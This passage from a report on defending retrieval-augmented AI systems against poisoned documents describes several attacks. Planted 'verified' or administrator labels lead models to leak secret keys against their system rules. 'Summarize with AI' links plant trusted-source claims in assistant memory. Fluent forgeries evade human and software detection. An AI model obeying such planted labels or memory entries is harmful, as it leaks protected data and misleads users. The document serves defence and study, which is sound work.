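Filtering out commands doesn't solve the problem either, because planted text can influence a model without telling it to do anything. Zhu (2026), in *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation*, tested text that only resembles a source record. A document might include a line that labels the document an official note, marks it as verified, or permits readers to quote it exactly. The application may use similar labels for its own trusted details, and the model receives both as plain text in the same prompt.

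In Zhu's experiments, the system's instructions prohibited the model from revealing secret values. A retrieved document contained a fake access key, and the user asked for the exact line it appeared in. Zhu counted how often each of six models revealed the key, generally over 200 trials per condition.

DeepSeek V4 Pro revealed the key in an average of 20.5% of trials when the document contained imitation metadata, compared with 30.0% when it contained ordinary injected commands. Without either, the rate was close to zero. GPT-5.5 revealed the key in 1.2% of trials with imitation metadata and 0.1% with injected commands. GLM-4.7 revealed the key so often without an attack that imitation metadata could not raise its rate much.

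The meaning of the label mattered. Qwen3.5-397B revealed the key in 68.0% of trials without a planted label and 69.0% with a nonsense label. The rate rose to 91.5% with a label that permitted disclosure and to 85.5% with one that presented the text as an administrator's instructions. The increase therefore can't come just from adding an extra line to the document.

Imitation metadata was also harder to detect than commands. A detector using DeepSeek caught 72.9% of the commands but only 2.0% of the imitation labels. One using Gemini caught all of the commands and 68.2% of the imitation labels.

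Zhu then put the same claim of authority in different parts of the prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro revealed the key in 25.0% of trials when the claim appeared as a label in the retrieved document, and in none when the prompt presented it as quoted text. Gemini 3.1 Pro Low completely ignored the document's label, but revealed the key in 87.0% of trials when the label came from the system.

Gemini may not reliably resist labels in documents. Zhu tested it twice with a retrieval pipeline modelled on LangChain, using an official-looking label each time. Gemini leaked the key in none of the trials in one test and in 29.0% of them in the other.

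A general warning about untrusted text did not reliably prevent leaks. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reduced the average leak rate from 20.67% to 13.17%, but on Qwen3.5-397B the rate rose from 85.4% to 93.5%. Zhu suggests that the warning may have drawn attention to the secret. A more specific defence separated the system's text from the documents and stated that labels inside documents are data and can't change the system's rules. This reduced DeepSeek's rate to 0.17%, although GLM-4.7 still leaked in 91.5% of trials in one retrieval test.

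These experiments measured leaked secrets, not false answers. A label such as "verified" might also make a model prefer a 90-day return period to the correct 30-day one, but Zhu didn't test this. A person could make the same mistake after opening the passage, so the application should clearly separate the document's text from its source record.

### Websites that plant themselves as trusted sources

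Some assistants save facts and preferences for later conversations. If an attacker gets a claim about a source into this memory, the claim can affect answers long after the original page is gone.

Microsoft found companies trying to do this for advertising. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. Many of the links were behind a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the reader's assistant with a request already filled in. The request was for a summary, but it also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted or authoritative source.

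Every company was a real business, and one sold security products. Free software for making these buttons was already available, including a package marketed as a way to get into AI systems' memories. Microsoft counted attempts and says their effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time, so we can't tell from its figures how many memories now contain such an entry.

An entry like this is especially misleading if the application presents it as part of the source record. In the shop, a reviewer who saw "trusted source" beside the new supplier's page would probably assume that a colleague had assessed the supplier, when the supplier might have written the recommendation itself. Microsoft also warns that an assistant may treat comments and forum posts on a trusted website as trusted too.

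Administrators should keep the list of approved sources in settings that neither the model nor a web page can change. If a saved memory influences an answer, the application could show the memory, the date it was saved and the link that created it. Microsoft 365 Copilot lets users view and delete saved memories in its settings, but a reviewer in a hurry is unlikely to look there before approving an answer.

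### Removing everything from a bad source

Reliable source records also help after someone discovers an attack. If the shop learns that a warehouse account has been planting pages, it needs to remove all of them, including those no customer or employee has complained about.

Kapelinski and Kreutz built RAGtrap to keep documents from changing or hiding their source details. When the system admits a passage, it saves a signed record with the passage's address, supplier, hash and time of arrival. It also indexes passages by supplier, so an operator can revoke a supplier, deleting all of its passages and blocking new ones. A separate index of hashes lets an investigator look up who supplied a suspicious passage without using a language model.

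To test revocation, Kapelinski and Kreutz created 206 documents that each mixed three poisoned passages with sound ones. Deleting every affected document removed 1,290 passages, of which 672 were sound. Revoking the attacker removed all 618 poisoned passages and no sound ones.

The result was perfect because the researchers had assigned every poisoned passage to one attacker and every sound passage to someone else. Real suppliers are often harder to separate. Revoking Wikipedia because of one vandalized article would also delete every sound passage taken from the site. If an attacker stole the customer-service manager's password, revoking her account would delete the shop's genuine policies. It would be better to revoke only what the account added or changed after the theft, which requires accurate dates as well as names.

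The hash lookup works only if the investigator has exactly the text that the system stored. In the test, it identified the source of 99% of the poisoned passages. This fell to 69% when the researchers first rewrote about 30% of the passages, and to 50% when they rewrote half. Investigators can avoid the problem by saving each retrieved passage's identifier with the answer. The lookup also returns no source if two suppliers submitted identical text, which is better than guessing.

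The records need fairly little storage and computing time. Each takes up 575 bytes, or 575 megabytes for a million passages, and signing one takes about 56 millionths of a second. The researchers ran everything in a computer's memory, so a working product would be slower. RAGtrap doesn't find poisoned documents by itself, so a person or another program has to identify the bad passage or supplier first.

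### RAGShield and the limits of signatures

RAGShield combines source records with checks on what documents contain. Its first layer admits only documents with a valid signature and removes hidden text. The second ranks trusted sources higher in the search results. The third compares each new document with existing ones and flags it if it contradicts an authoritative source, lacks support elsewhere or makes unusual claims. The fourth adds trust details to the model's prompt and to the citations. The fifth shows the answer normally, shows it with a warning or blocks it, and records the decision.

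To adjust the ranking, Patil multiplies each passage's similarity score by a trust value for its source:

new score = similarity × trust^α

The trust value ranges from 0.1 for an unknown source to 1.0 for an official one such as the US Code. Raising α makes trust count for more, and setting it to zero turns the adjustment off. Suppose α is 1 and the planted 90-day page has a similarity of 0.90 and a trust value of 0.1. Its new score is 0.09, so the real policy, with a similarity of 0.80, a trust value of 1.0 and a score of 0.80, ranks well above it.

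The same formula can give a sound but unfamiliar document a low score. If the new supplier's guarantee has a similarity of 0.90 and a trust value of 0.1, it also scores 0.09. The reviewer may never see it, even if the customer is asking about that guarantee. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), another layered defence that weights sources, reduced attack success from 79% to 1% against an attacker who didn't adapt to it. But it recovers the correct answer only while poisoned passages are a minority of those retrieved, and its source weighting helps only under certain assumptions about the provenance labels.

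Patil tested RAGShield with 500 passages, 63 attack documents and 200 questions.

| Attacker | No defence | Signatures and hidden-text removal | First three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no signature | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attacker using hidden text | 8.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider with a valid signature | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
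| Insider who knows how RAGShield works | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider who edits existing documents | – | – | 17.5% |

*Percentages are attack success rates.*

Signatures did not help against insiders. A signature can show who supplied a text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text is true. Eve could sign her false sales report with her own valid key. An attacker with a stolen account could do the same under someone else's name, and the display would give the reviewer a false reason to trust the report.

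RAGShield compared only new documents with others, which stopped the insiders who added pages but left edits to existing pages unchecked. Patil changed one number in each of 20 documents, for example turning 1788 into 1789, and RAGShield missed these edits. A saved hash would reveal such an edit, but someone who knows the correct figure would still need to approve the new version.

The comparisons also depend on the existing documents being mostly sound. When Patil poisoned 5% of the collection before turning RAGShield on, 5.7% of attacks succeeded, and with 10% poisoned, 12.9% succeeded. An organisation that adds such a system to an old document store therefore needs to review the documents first.

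The zeros in the table are probably too optimistic for real use. The collection was small, and the result stayed at 0.0% across a wide range of detection settings, which suggests that most test attacks were easy to recognise. Patil used a simpler substitute for real digital signatures and only simulated the layer that gives trust details to the model. Kapelinski and Kreutz note that a later version of the paper makes different claims, so these results apply only to the April 2026 version.

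### Showing the record to the model as well

Once the application itself displays the source record, a designer can decide separately whether to put the record in the model's prompt too. This is worth trying because a model given the owners and dates could explain that customer service allows 30 days and that a page from a warehouse account says 90. It could also tell an employee that the 14-day policy is from 2023.

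Source labels can influence models in harmful ways. In Zhu's experiment, a claim of authority from the system affected Gemini, and it also raised the rate at which DeepSeek V4 Pro revealed the key from zero to 15.0% of trials. If an application copies "official policy" from a file's properties into its own trusted labels, an attacker who can edit those properties gains the same influence. Gemini's resistance to labels inside documents wouldn't help, because the false label would come from the system.

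Better information also doesn't guarantee a better answer, as the mixed results in *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* showed. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that models can notice a contradiction in the retrieved text and still act on the poisoned claim. For example, a shop's agent might write that two return policies conflict but still approve the refund.

Yu and colleagues restrict where information from retrieved documents can go within the system, so safety doesn't depend on the model detecting poisoned text. Across five collections, this reduced the attack success rate by 92.4% compared with an undefended system. For high-risk actions, such restrictions look more promising than adding a line about a document's owner to the prompt.

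A designer who gives the model source details should take them only from the document store and keep them separate from the retrieved text. Plain facts such as "owner: warehouse account" may be safer than verdicts such as "trusted". When Zhu added neutral metadata to a document, DeepSeek V4 Pro revealed the key in only 0.5% of trials, far less often than with a claim of authority. However, plain facts may be less helpful to the model in choosing the right document. The designer should compare answers with and without the details, using the organisation's own questions and some poisoned passages.

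The model may misstate a source detail in its answer, so the reviewer's display should come directly from the store. If the answer attributes the 90-day policy to customer service but the display shows a warehouse account, the reviewer should rely on the display and open the passage before approving anything.

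## Placing source details on the reviewer's screen

An accurate owner's name is only useful if the reviewer sees it. Designers can print it beside the passage, show it when the reviewer hovers over a marker, or put it behind a click. They must also decide whether the details describe a whole answer, a passage or a single claim, how many details to include, and whether to write "changed two days ago" or give the exact time. No published experiment appears to have compared these layouts using poisoned passages. The nearest evidence comes from studies of citations, tools for checking AI answers, and web browsers that used to name a site's owner.

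### Beside the passage, on hover or behind a click

Hiding source details until the reviewer hovers or clicks keeps the answer easy to read. Hovering takes less effort than clicking, but most phones can't show a hover preview. A click can open a full record, including editing rights and earlier versions, which wouldn't fit beside a passage. But the reviewer has to decide to look, and she has no reason to if a forged return policy looks real.

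*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) examines how nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, present their references. The study collected 1,517 references by putting 30 questions to each assistant in the first week of July 2025. All nine placed references within the text of the answer, six repeated them in a sidebar, and five repeated them at the foot. Eight displayed a web address, seven an icon, seven some text and five a number. A reviewer who sees only a number has to hover or click to learn even the source's location, which a web address would show her immediately.

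The pair also asked 12 students to use all nine assistants and judge whether the answers were accurate, without mentioning the references. The students used the references most on ChatGPT, where they hovered over them about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time. The sample is small, and the assistants may look different now. Tracking mouse movements also misses anyone who reads a visible address without pointing at it, so these figures are better evidence about hidden details than about visible ones.

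People who do open sources can catch an AI system's errors. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and participants accepted it in nine of them. Participants then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. One participant was calculating how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square, and realised only after checking sources that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

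Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. Each answered eight two-choice questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both, or neither.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
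| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources reduced overreliance (accepting a wrong AI output) by 10 percentage points when the AI gave no explanation and by about 6 points when it gave one, as real assistants usually do. Even with sources, more than three-quarters of participants who saw an explanation agreed with a wrong answer. The questions were deliberately hard, so a reviewer who knows the subject would probably agree with wrong answers less often.

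Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. Participants spent about twice as long on a question when they opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

These sources were real and mostly accurate, so a participant who opened one could find the right fact and prefer it to Theta's. But in a poisoned document store, an employee who opened the planted return policy would read "90 days" again. She would need to know who owned the page and where it was stored, so the screen should show those details beside the passage.

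### Citations that reassure people who don't read them

A citation can make an answer seem more trustworthy even if nobody opens it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. The citations were bare numbers that revealed a web address on hover. For some participants, the addresses came from other people's questions and had nothing to do with the answer.

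Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for demographic differences, Ding and colleagues found that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but answers with random citations were trusted 0.27 points less than those with genuine ones. By that calculation, random citations still raised trust by about 0.13 points. Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, about 10%.

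According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. The gain was small, at 0.13 points. Random citations also scored lower than genuine ones overall, which is odd because the two looked identical to anyone who didn't hover over them. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which can make chance differences between groups look significant. When participants checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the rating for answers without citations.

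Participants who checked citations also tended to trust the answers less. This is a correlation, so doubt may lead people to check, or the address they find may make them doubtful. Checking a random citation didn't noticeably reduce their trust in the chatbot's later answers. A reviewer who finds one bad source may therefore be no more careful with the next.

Kim and colleagues found a similar effect on confidence. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation, adding sources raised participants' confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although they opened a source only 28% of the time. Twenty-nine people wrote that they had rejected answers without sources. An answer based on a planted page can cite that page, so it would pass their check.

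A line with an owner and a date could be even more reassuring than a number, because it looks as if someone has already checked the document. A green tick or the word "verified" would make this worse. If the software has only confirmed that a file exists, the screen should show "file found".

### The owner's name in the address bar

Keeping a detail in view doesn't guarantee that people will use it. The closest test of an "owner" label comes from web browsers. A company can pay for an Extended Validation certificate, which the issuer grants after confirming the company's legal identity. Browsers used to display the company's name and country beside the web address, in the hope that someone on a forged bank page would notice that the bank's name was missing.

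Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested this on Chrome users over two weeks in January 2019. They hid the owner's name from 1% of users and compared them with another 1% who could still see it, with millions of people in each group. If the name mattered, those who couldn't see it should have been more cautious on sites that normally displayed one.

People behaved almost the same whether or not Chrome showed the name. They submitted forms at a rate of 43.49% without it and 43.45% with it, were just as willing to let Chrome fill in their credit card details, and didn't leave the pages any sooner. Among the 20 most visited sites with these certificates, one had fewer visits when Chrome hid the name, though ordinary variation in browsing might account for that.

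People clicked to open the panel with details about the site on 0.25% of page loads when they could see the name, and on 0.02% when they couldn't. But they rarely did anything more once the panel was open. Thompson and colleagues suggest that some of these clicks were accidents, because the name made a larger target, or that people were curious but didn't use the name to make decisions.

In a separate survey, 1,242 people in the United States and Britain looked at a picture of a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC. Some saw the correct country beside the owner's name, some saw none, and others saw Mexico, Russia or Brazil. The country did not significantly affect how comfortable they felt logging in. At most 8% of the American and 5% of the British participants in any group noticed something odd about it. One participant who noticed the Mexican code still thought the page seemed legitimate.

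Showing people the web address worked little better. Thompson and colleagues showed another group a Google login page whose address started like Google's but belonged to the link-shortening service TinyURL. When asked to identify the site, 85% said it was Google. Seven ways of displaying the address, including one that showed only the part identifying the site's owner, produced no significant difference in how comfortable people felt.

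The browser makers moved the owner's name out of the address bar later that year. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, announced that from version 77 people would have to click the lock icon to see it, because the label "does not protect users as intended". Firefox 70 made a similar change. In *Intent to Ship*, a message proposing the Firefox change, Hofmann (2019) cited serious doubts that users notice when a positive indicator is absent. Mozilla's *Improved Security and Privacy Indicators in Firefox 70* (2019) lists having to notice that absence among the design's biggest drawbacks.

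The PKI Consortium (2019), a certificate industry group, defended the certificates using the example of Bank of America, whose certificate gives a company registration number and a confirmed business location. The group argued that these details show who controls a site and give the police and customers someone to pursue if something goes wrong. That is a good reason to keep the information, but it doesn't show that people use it when deciding whether to log in.

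These results only partly carry over to reviewing retrieved text. A reviewer has been asked to assess the source, while someone visiting a bank's website to pay a bill hasn't been asked to check who owns the site. The Chrome experiment also hid the name on genuine sites, where carrying on as usual was the right decision. It therefore shows that people overlook a missing name, but it doesn't measure how often forged sites would have fooled them.

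A bad passage in a company's document store is also more likely to have an unexpected owner than no owner. Reviewers are more likely to notice "Temporary warehouse account" above a return policy than a two-letter country code, especially if the next passage belongs to customer service. An owner label will therefore probably work better for reviewers than it did in browsers. But most people in the surveys overlooked a wrong detail that was in plain view, so designers shouldn't rely on reviewers to notice an empty field.

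### All the details or only the unusual ones

Thompson and colleagues recommend active warnings when a site's identity looks suspicious, instead of small, reassuring labels that users have to notice. They cite earlier research in which redesigned warnings about insecure connections persuaded more people to turn back. A review screen could likewise show source details only when something is unusual, such as an edit by someone outside the department that owns the document. The reviewer would have less to read, and any details that appeared would stand out.

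However, an empty space could mean that the software found nothing unusual, that it failed to reach the document store, or that nobody wrote a rule for this kind of problem. An attacker who knows the rules can also try to avoid triggering them.

Always showing the same details lets reviewers learn what normal documents look like. They can then use knowledge that the software lacks. For example, a reviewer may know that the listed owner of a return policy works in the cafeteria. But if an answer uses ten passages with ten details each, she is unlikely to read all 100.

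A sensible compromise is one short line that always appears in the same place, with an extra sentence when something is unusual. Warnings that block the whole page suit rare and serious problems, but showing one for every unfamiliar document would be excessive, since a company receives pages from new suppliers all the time.

### One answer, one passage or one claim

Showing source details once for the whole answer takes up the least space. A summary such as "Based on five documents, most of them owned by Customer Service" is quick to read, but it doesn't show that one document came from the warehouse. If a false figure in the answer came from that document, the summary would be true but would still mislead the reviewer.

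Attaching details to each claim is much more precise. A reviewer who cares only about the return period can check the source of "90 days" and skip the rest. But this relies on the model's passage numbers, which can be wrong, and a long answer would repeat the same owner and date many times.

Details for each passage don't depend on those numbers, because the owner and location belong to the document the passage came from.

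The designer must also decide how much of the document to show with these details. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, about 30% of them wrong. One group could open the full article as a PDF, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third read a language model's explanation of the answer.

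| Support | Time per answer | Judgements that were right | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | about 81% | about 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | about 40% | about 2% |

*The last two columns are estimates. They follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The times cover correct judgements only.*

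Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but they differed greatly in how well they caught mistakes. People who read the model's explanation accepted nearly everything, so they did well on the correct answers but missed more than half of the wrong ones. They also trusted the AI system that produced the answers more than the other groups did. Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify each answer, so an explanation that gave arguments on both sides might do less harm.

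The three paragraphs were a good compromise. They saved almost 13 seconds per answer compared with the full article, and people caught at least as many errors. However, people probably rejected more correct answers, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm them. For answers that were lists or summaries, accuracy was highest with the full article, although the difference between it and the paragraphs could have been due to chance. A review screen should therefore show the passage and link to the whole document.

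The researchers excluded articles for which people had hardly opened the supporting material, so the results show how well people judge with each kind of support once they look at it, but not how many would look. In this study, the wrong answers disagreed with the article, whereas a poisoned passage would support the wrong answer. Showing the passage therefore helps a reviewer catch the model's mistakes, and showing the source details gives her a chance of spotting a poisoned passage.

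### Plain words or raw values

"Edited 2 days ago by someone outside Finance" is much easier to understand than an account number and a timestamp. It also saves the reviewer from having to look up the account in the staff directory to see whether it belongs to someone in Finance. Even correct names can be unhelpful without this kind of translation. Thompson and colleagues give the example of the personal finance site Mint, whose verified owner appeared in browsers as "Intuit Inc.", a name that many Mint customers might not have recognised.

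Raw values are more precise, and an investigator needs them. "2 days ago" becomes wrong if someone saves the screen and reads it a week later. "Outside Finance" depends on a staff directory, which may be out of date after a reorganisation. The screen should show the plain sentence first, with the calendar date in it, and keep the account name and exact time one click away.

### Two versions of the same screen

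Suppose a customer wants a refund for a faulty kettle she bought 70 days ago. The shop's agent has retrieved the planted page and proposes to pay. An employee has to approve or refuse. In the weak version, she sees this:

> Refund recommended. The customer is within the 90-day return period. ✓ Source 3
>
> If she hovers over "Source 3": returns-policy-APPROVED.pdf, owner u48213, modified 2026-10-05T14:07:33Z, score 0.93

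The better version keeps the recommendation and puts two passages beside it:

> "Customers may return a faulty kettle within 90 days of purchase."
>
> Owner: temporary warehouse account. Location: Customer uploads (any employee can add files). Text changed: 5 October 2026 (2 days ago). Approval: not recorded.
>
> Unusual: Customer Service owns the shop's other return policies.
>
> "Customers may return a faulty kettle within 30 days of purchase."
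>
> Owner: Customer Service. Location: Policies. Text changed: 12 March 2026. Approval: approved.

The details are now visible without hovering, because most people in the citation studies didn't look at hidden details. The screen also shows the passage, so the employee can check that the agent read it correctly. Each passage has its own details, displayed outside the model's text, which makes the two owners easy to compare.

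The green tick is gone because it meant only that the file existed. The file name now appears only after a click, because the attacker chose it and put "APPROVED" in it. The approval status now comes from the approval system, and "not recorded" replaces a blank that the employee might have overlooked. The match score is gone because a planted page can match the question perfectly.

"Temporary warehouse account" replaces the account number, and the date is now in a form people use. With the sentence beginning "Unusual", the employee doesn't have to remember which department is responsible for return policies. To produce that sentence, the software needs a list of the departments responsible for each subject, which someone at the shop has to keep up to date.

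That sentence states a fact without calling the page suspicious. The new supplier's two-year guarantee might appear with the note "Unusual: first document from this supplier". The employee would then know to call the supplier before relying on the guarantee, whereas a red "untrusted source" label might lead her to reject a valid one.

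## Judging a retrieved passage by its text and its source

An employee who sees the 90-day and 30-day return policies side by side can compare their wording and their origins. Most people start by reading the text, which is enough to catch clumsy attacks, but most readers miss a well-written forgery.

### What the text gives away

In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) asked ten people with experience in language research to rate 600 documents, 150 of them ordinary and 450 poisoned. The poisoned documents were split equally among three attacks. The oldest attack swaps words until the search software ranks the text highly, which leaves the text nearly gibberish. Qian's version of PoisonedRAG reads somewhat better. Qian's own attack starts from a genuine passage on the topic and keeps it readable.

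The annotators scored each document from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Qian counted a document as flagged if its combined suspiciousness score was 4 or more.

| Kind of document | Fluency | Plausibility | Suspiciousness | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.52 | 4.38 | 1.42 | 7.3% |
| Word-swapping attack | 1.87 | 2.31 | 4.24 | 83.3% |
| PoisonedRAG | 2.83 | 3.12 | 3.58 | 56.7% |
| Qian's fluent attack | 4.03 | 3.71 | 1.94 | 14.7% |

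The last figure amounts to 22 of 150 fluent forgeries, compared with 11 of 150 ordinary documents. This difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.064). Qian warns that the study was large enough to detect only big differences, so it doesn't prove that people can't tell the fluent forgeries from ordinary text. The forgeries scored slightly worse on every quality, and a larger study might well confirm the gap.

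The annotators judged whether a passage sounded factual without checking whether it was true. Three-quarters of what they read was poisoned, much of it obviously, which may have made the fluent forgeries look better by comparison.

In a smaller test, three volunteers who had edited Wikipedia predicted which passages would survive a first review there. They expected 78% of the fluent forgeries to survive, compared with 34% of the PoisonedRAG passages and 12% of the word-swapped ones. The test included no genuine passages, so it doesn't show how many of those the volunteers would have rejected. Unlike the volunteers, real Wikipedia reviewers can also look at the account that posted a page and its editing history.

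Software that looks for odd text also misses most fluent forgeries. One of Qian's filters measures how unlikely the wording is according to a language model. It caught 94.2% of the word-swapped documents but only 8.7% of the fluent ones, not much more than the 5% or so of ordinary documents it would flag at the same threshold. GPT-4, acting as a judge, caught 14.2% of the fluent forgeries, almost the same share as the human annotators.

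In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) describe the signs that older attacks leave behind. Some attacks paste the user's likely question into the document, and others add strings of meaningless words. Both can cause strange formatting or sentences that don't fit their surroundings. To see whether a model would notice, the team had GPT-4o mini sort medical documents into ordinary and poisoned. It caught every document from two attacks that garble the text, and 86.4% from a third attack. It caught only 27.6% of the documents with injected commands, 2.6% of the team's own fluent forgeries and 1.1% of the PoisonedRAG documents.

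That last result differs from the 56.7% that Qian's annotators flagged, but the documents were also different. Qian's PoisonedRAG texts read badly, while those in the *MIRAGE* test were ordinary prose with the question placed in front. GPT-4o mini also flagged documents very cautiously. It never flagged an ordinary one, so it probably missed forgeries that a less cautious model would have caught. It is a small model from 2024, and stronger ones may do better, but no model can tell from the wording alone whether a shop allows 30 days or 90.

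A few signs in the text, such as gibberish or a visible instruction to an AI system, are enough for a reviewer to report a passage whatever its source. A question repeated word for word is weaker evidence, because many honest help pages begin with one.

Good writing, however, is no reason to trust a passage. Qian's attack even encourages phrases such as "verified sources". Both fluent attacks build on genuine documents, so much of the surrounding text may be correct. A reviewer who confirms two other facts in the passage has therefore learned little about whether the important claim is true.

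### Five questions about the source

If the text looks normal, the reviewer can turn to the source record. The five questions below help her decide whether to accept the passage, seek a second source, hold the answer or action while she asks someone, or report the passage to whoever handles security. The first questions use what the screen already shows, and the slower checks are only for passages that need them. Nobody appears to have tested this procedure on reviewers.

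| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does this owner normally write on this subject? | Go to question 2 | Seek a second source (question 4) |
| 2. Is this the official location? | Go to question 3 | Seek a second source (question 4) |
| 3. Does the date fit the content? | Accept if a mistake would be cheap; otherwise go to question 4 | Seek a second source (question 4) |
| 4. Does another source with a different owner agree? | Accept | If it disagrees, hold; also report the passage if its owner or location is wrong. If there is no other source, go to question 5 |
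| 5. Has this source been used before, with the same text? | Accept if a mistake would be cheap; otherwise hold | Hold and ask the person responsible for the subject |

Whether a source's owner is an authority depends on the subject. The warehouse is probably the shop's best source on how many kettles are in stock, but it doesn't decide how long customers have to return one. A general trust score for the warehouse would hide this difference.

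To judge where a passage came from, the reviewer needs to know the official location from experience or from a list the organisation keeps. She shouldn't take it from a link in the passage, because an attacker can write "see our official policy page" above an address that only resembles the shop's.

A passage's date is most useful when the reviewer compares it with the claims in the text. A page labeled "unchanged since 2023" that first appeared on Monday deserves a closer look, as does a recent, unannounced change to a policy. If the passage is an old version, the reviewer can use the current one and ask the owner to archive the old one.

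The second source needs a different owner because attackers can plant several documents that agree with each other, as in PoisonedRAG. Five passages from one account therefore count as one source. A different owner isn't always enough, since a colleague may have copied the false figure into a newsletter. The agreement is much more convincing if the newsletter is older than the suspicious edit. This comparison is also the check most likely to expose a false report by a colleague in the right department, as in the ConfusedPilot example.

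Past use comes last because even a long record of it shows only that earlier reviewers found no problem. That record can help a reviewer decide on a low-risk question when she has nothing to compare the passage with.

In the kettle example, the employee needs only two of the questions to deal with the planted page. A temporary warehouse account doesn't normally write return policies, so she looks for a second source and finds that the Customer Service policy allows 30 days instead of 90. She holds the refund and reports the page.

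She then checks the 30-day policy the same way. It has the expected owner and is in the Policies folder, and its March date fits the last approved change. She can accept it and refuse the refund, since the shop can still pay later if she is wrong. For an action that is hard to reverse, such as deleting a customer's records, she would look for a second source even if the owner, location and date were normal.

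### Why most flagged passages are sound

If poisoned passages are rare, most passages with two or three warning signs will be sound, even though they can look certain to be poisoned.

Suppose a company's system retrieves 10,000 passages, of which 20 are poisoned, and software flags any passage that has an unexpected owner and was edited this week. If that description fits 80% of the poisoned passages and 4% of the sound ones, the software flags 16 poisoned passages and about 399 sound ones. Only about 4% of the 415 flagged passages are then poisoned.

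Suppose the software also requires the passage to be outside the official folder, as 90% of the poisoned passages and 10% of the sound ones are.

| | Poisoned | Sound | Total | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All passages | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Unexpected owner and edited this week | 16 | 399 | 415 | 4% |
| Also outside the official folder | 14 | 40 | 54 | 27% |

*All the numbers are invented. The last row assumes that the signs are independent within each group, so that passages with an unexpected owner and a recent edit are no more likely than others to be outside the official folder.*

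The same result follows from a short formula:

odds after = odds before × (share of poisoned passages with the sign ÷ share of sound passages with the sign)

The odds start at 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. The owner and edit date multiply them by 20 (80% divided by 4%), and the location multiplies them by 9 (90% divided by 10%). That gives odds of 180 to 499, or a probability of about 27%.

Reviewers can learn little from the text of a good forgery. Qian's annotators flagged 14.7% of the fluent forgeries and 7.3% of the ordinary documents, so by the formula, a flag would only double the odds that a passage is forged. If reviewers flagged passages at those rates in this example, they would flag roughly 730 passages, including about 3 of the 20 poisoned ones.

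Combining source details works much better, but 40 of the 54 passages in the last row are still sound. A reviewer who deleted all 54 would mostly remove good documents and still miss about six poisoned ones. She would do better to look for a second source for each of the 54, which might take an afternoon, though checking all 10,000 this way would be impractical.

The result depends heavily on how common poisoning is, which a real company is unlikely to know. If only 2 of the 10,000 passages were poisoned, the same signs would flag about 41 passages, and fewer than 4% of those would be poisoned.

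The assumption that the signs occur independently is also generous. Temporary workers may write sound notes and save them in a temporary folder, in which case an unexpected owner and an unofficial location would often occur together. If 60% of the sound passages with an unexpected owner and a recent edit were also outside the official folder, instead of 10%, the software would flag about 254 passages, of which fewer than 6% would be poisoned. A company can check the assumption by counting how often the signs occur together in documents it knows to be sound.

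The calculation also fails when an attacker has an insider's access. If an employee in Customer Service edits the real policy, or an outsider does so with her password, the owner and folder will be as expected. The 80% and 90% figures are for attackers without that access, and both could be close to zero for an attacker who has it.

Suppose insiders planted 10 of the 20 poisoned passages and none of those 10 shows either sign. The software would then flag about 47 passages, 7 of them poisoned, and miss the other 13 poisoned passages.

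Adding more signs of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the insider has legitimate access to everything those signs measure. The reviewer needs evidence that the insider doesn't control, such as last month's version of the policy or the terms printed on the customer's receipt. For large payments, a second source is therefore worth looking for even if the passage has no warning signs.

### Poisoned or only unfamiliar

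The new supplier's page promising a two-year guarantee has almost the same source details as the planted return policy. Its owner is new to the shop, it isn't in the Policies folder, it arrived this week, and no accepted answer has relied on it. Software that counts unusual details would give the two pages similar scores.

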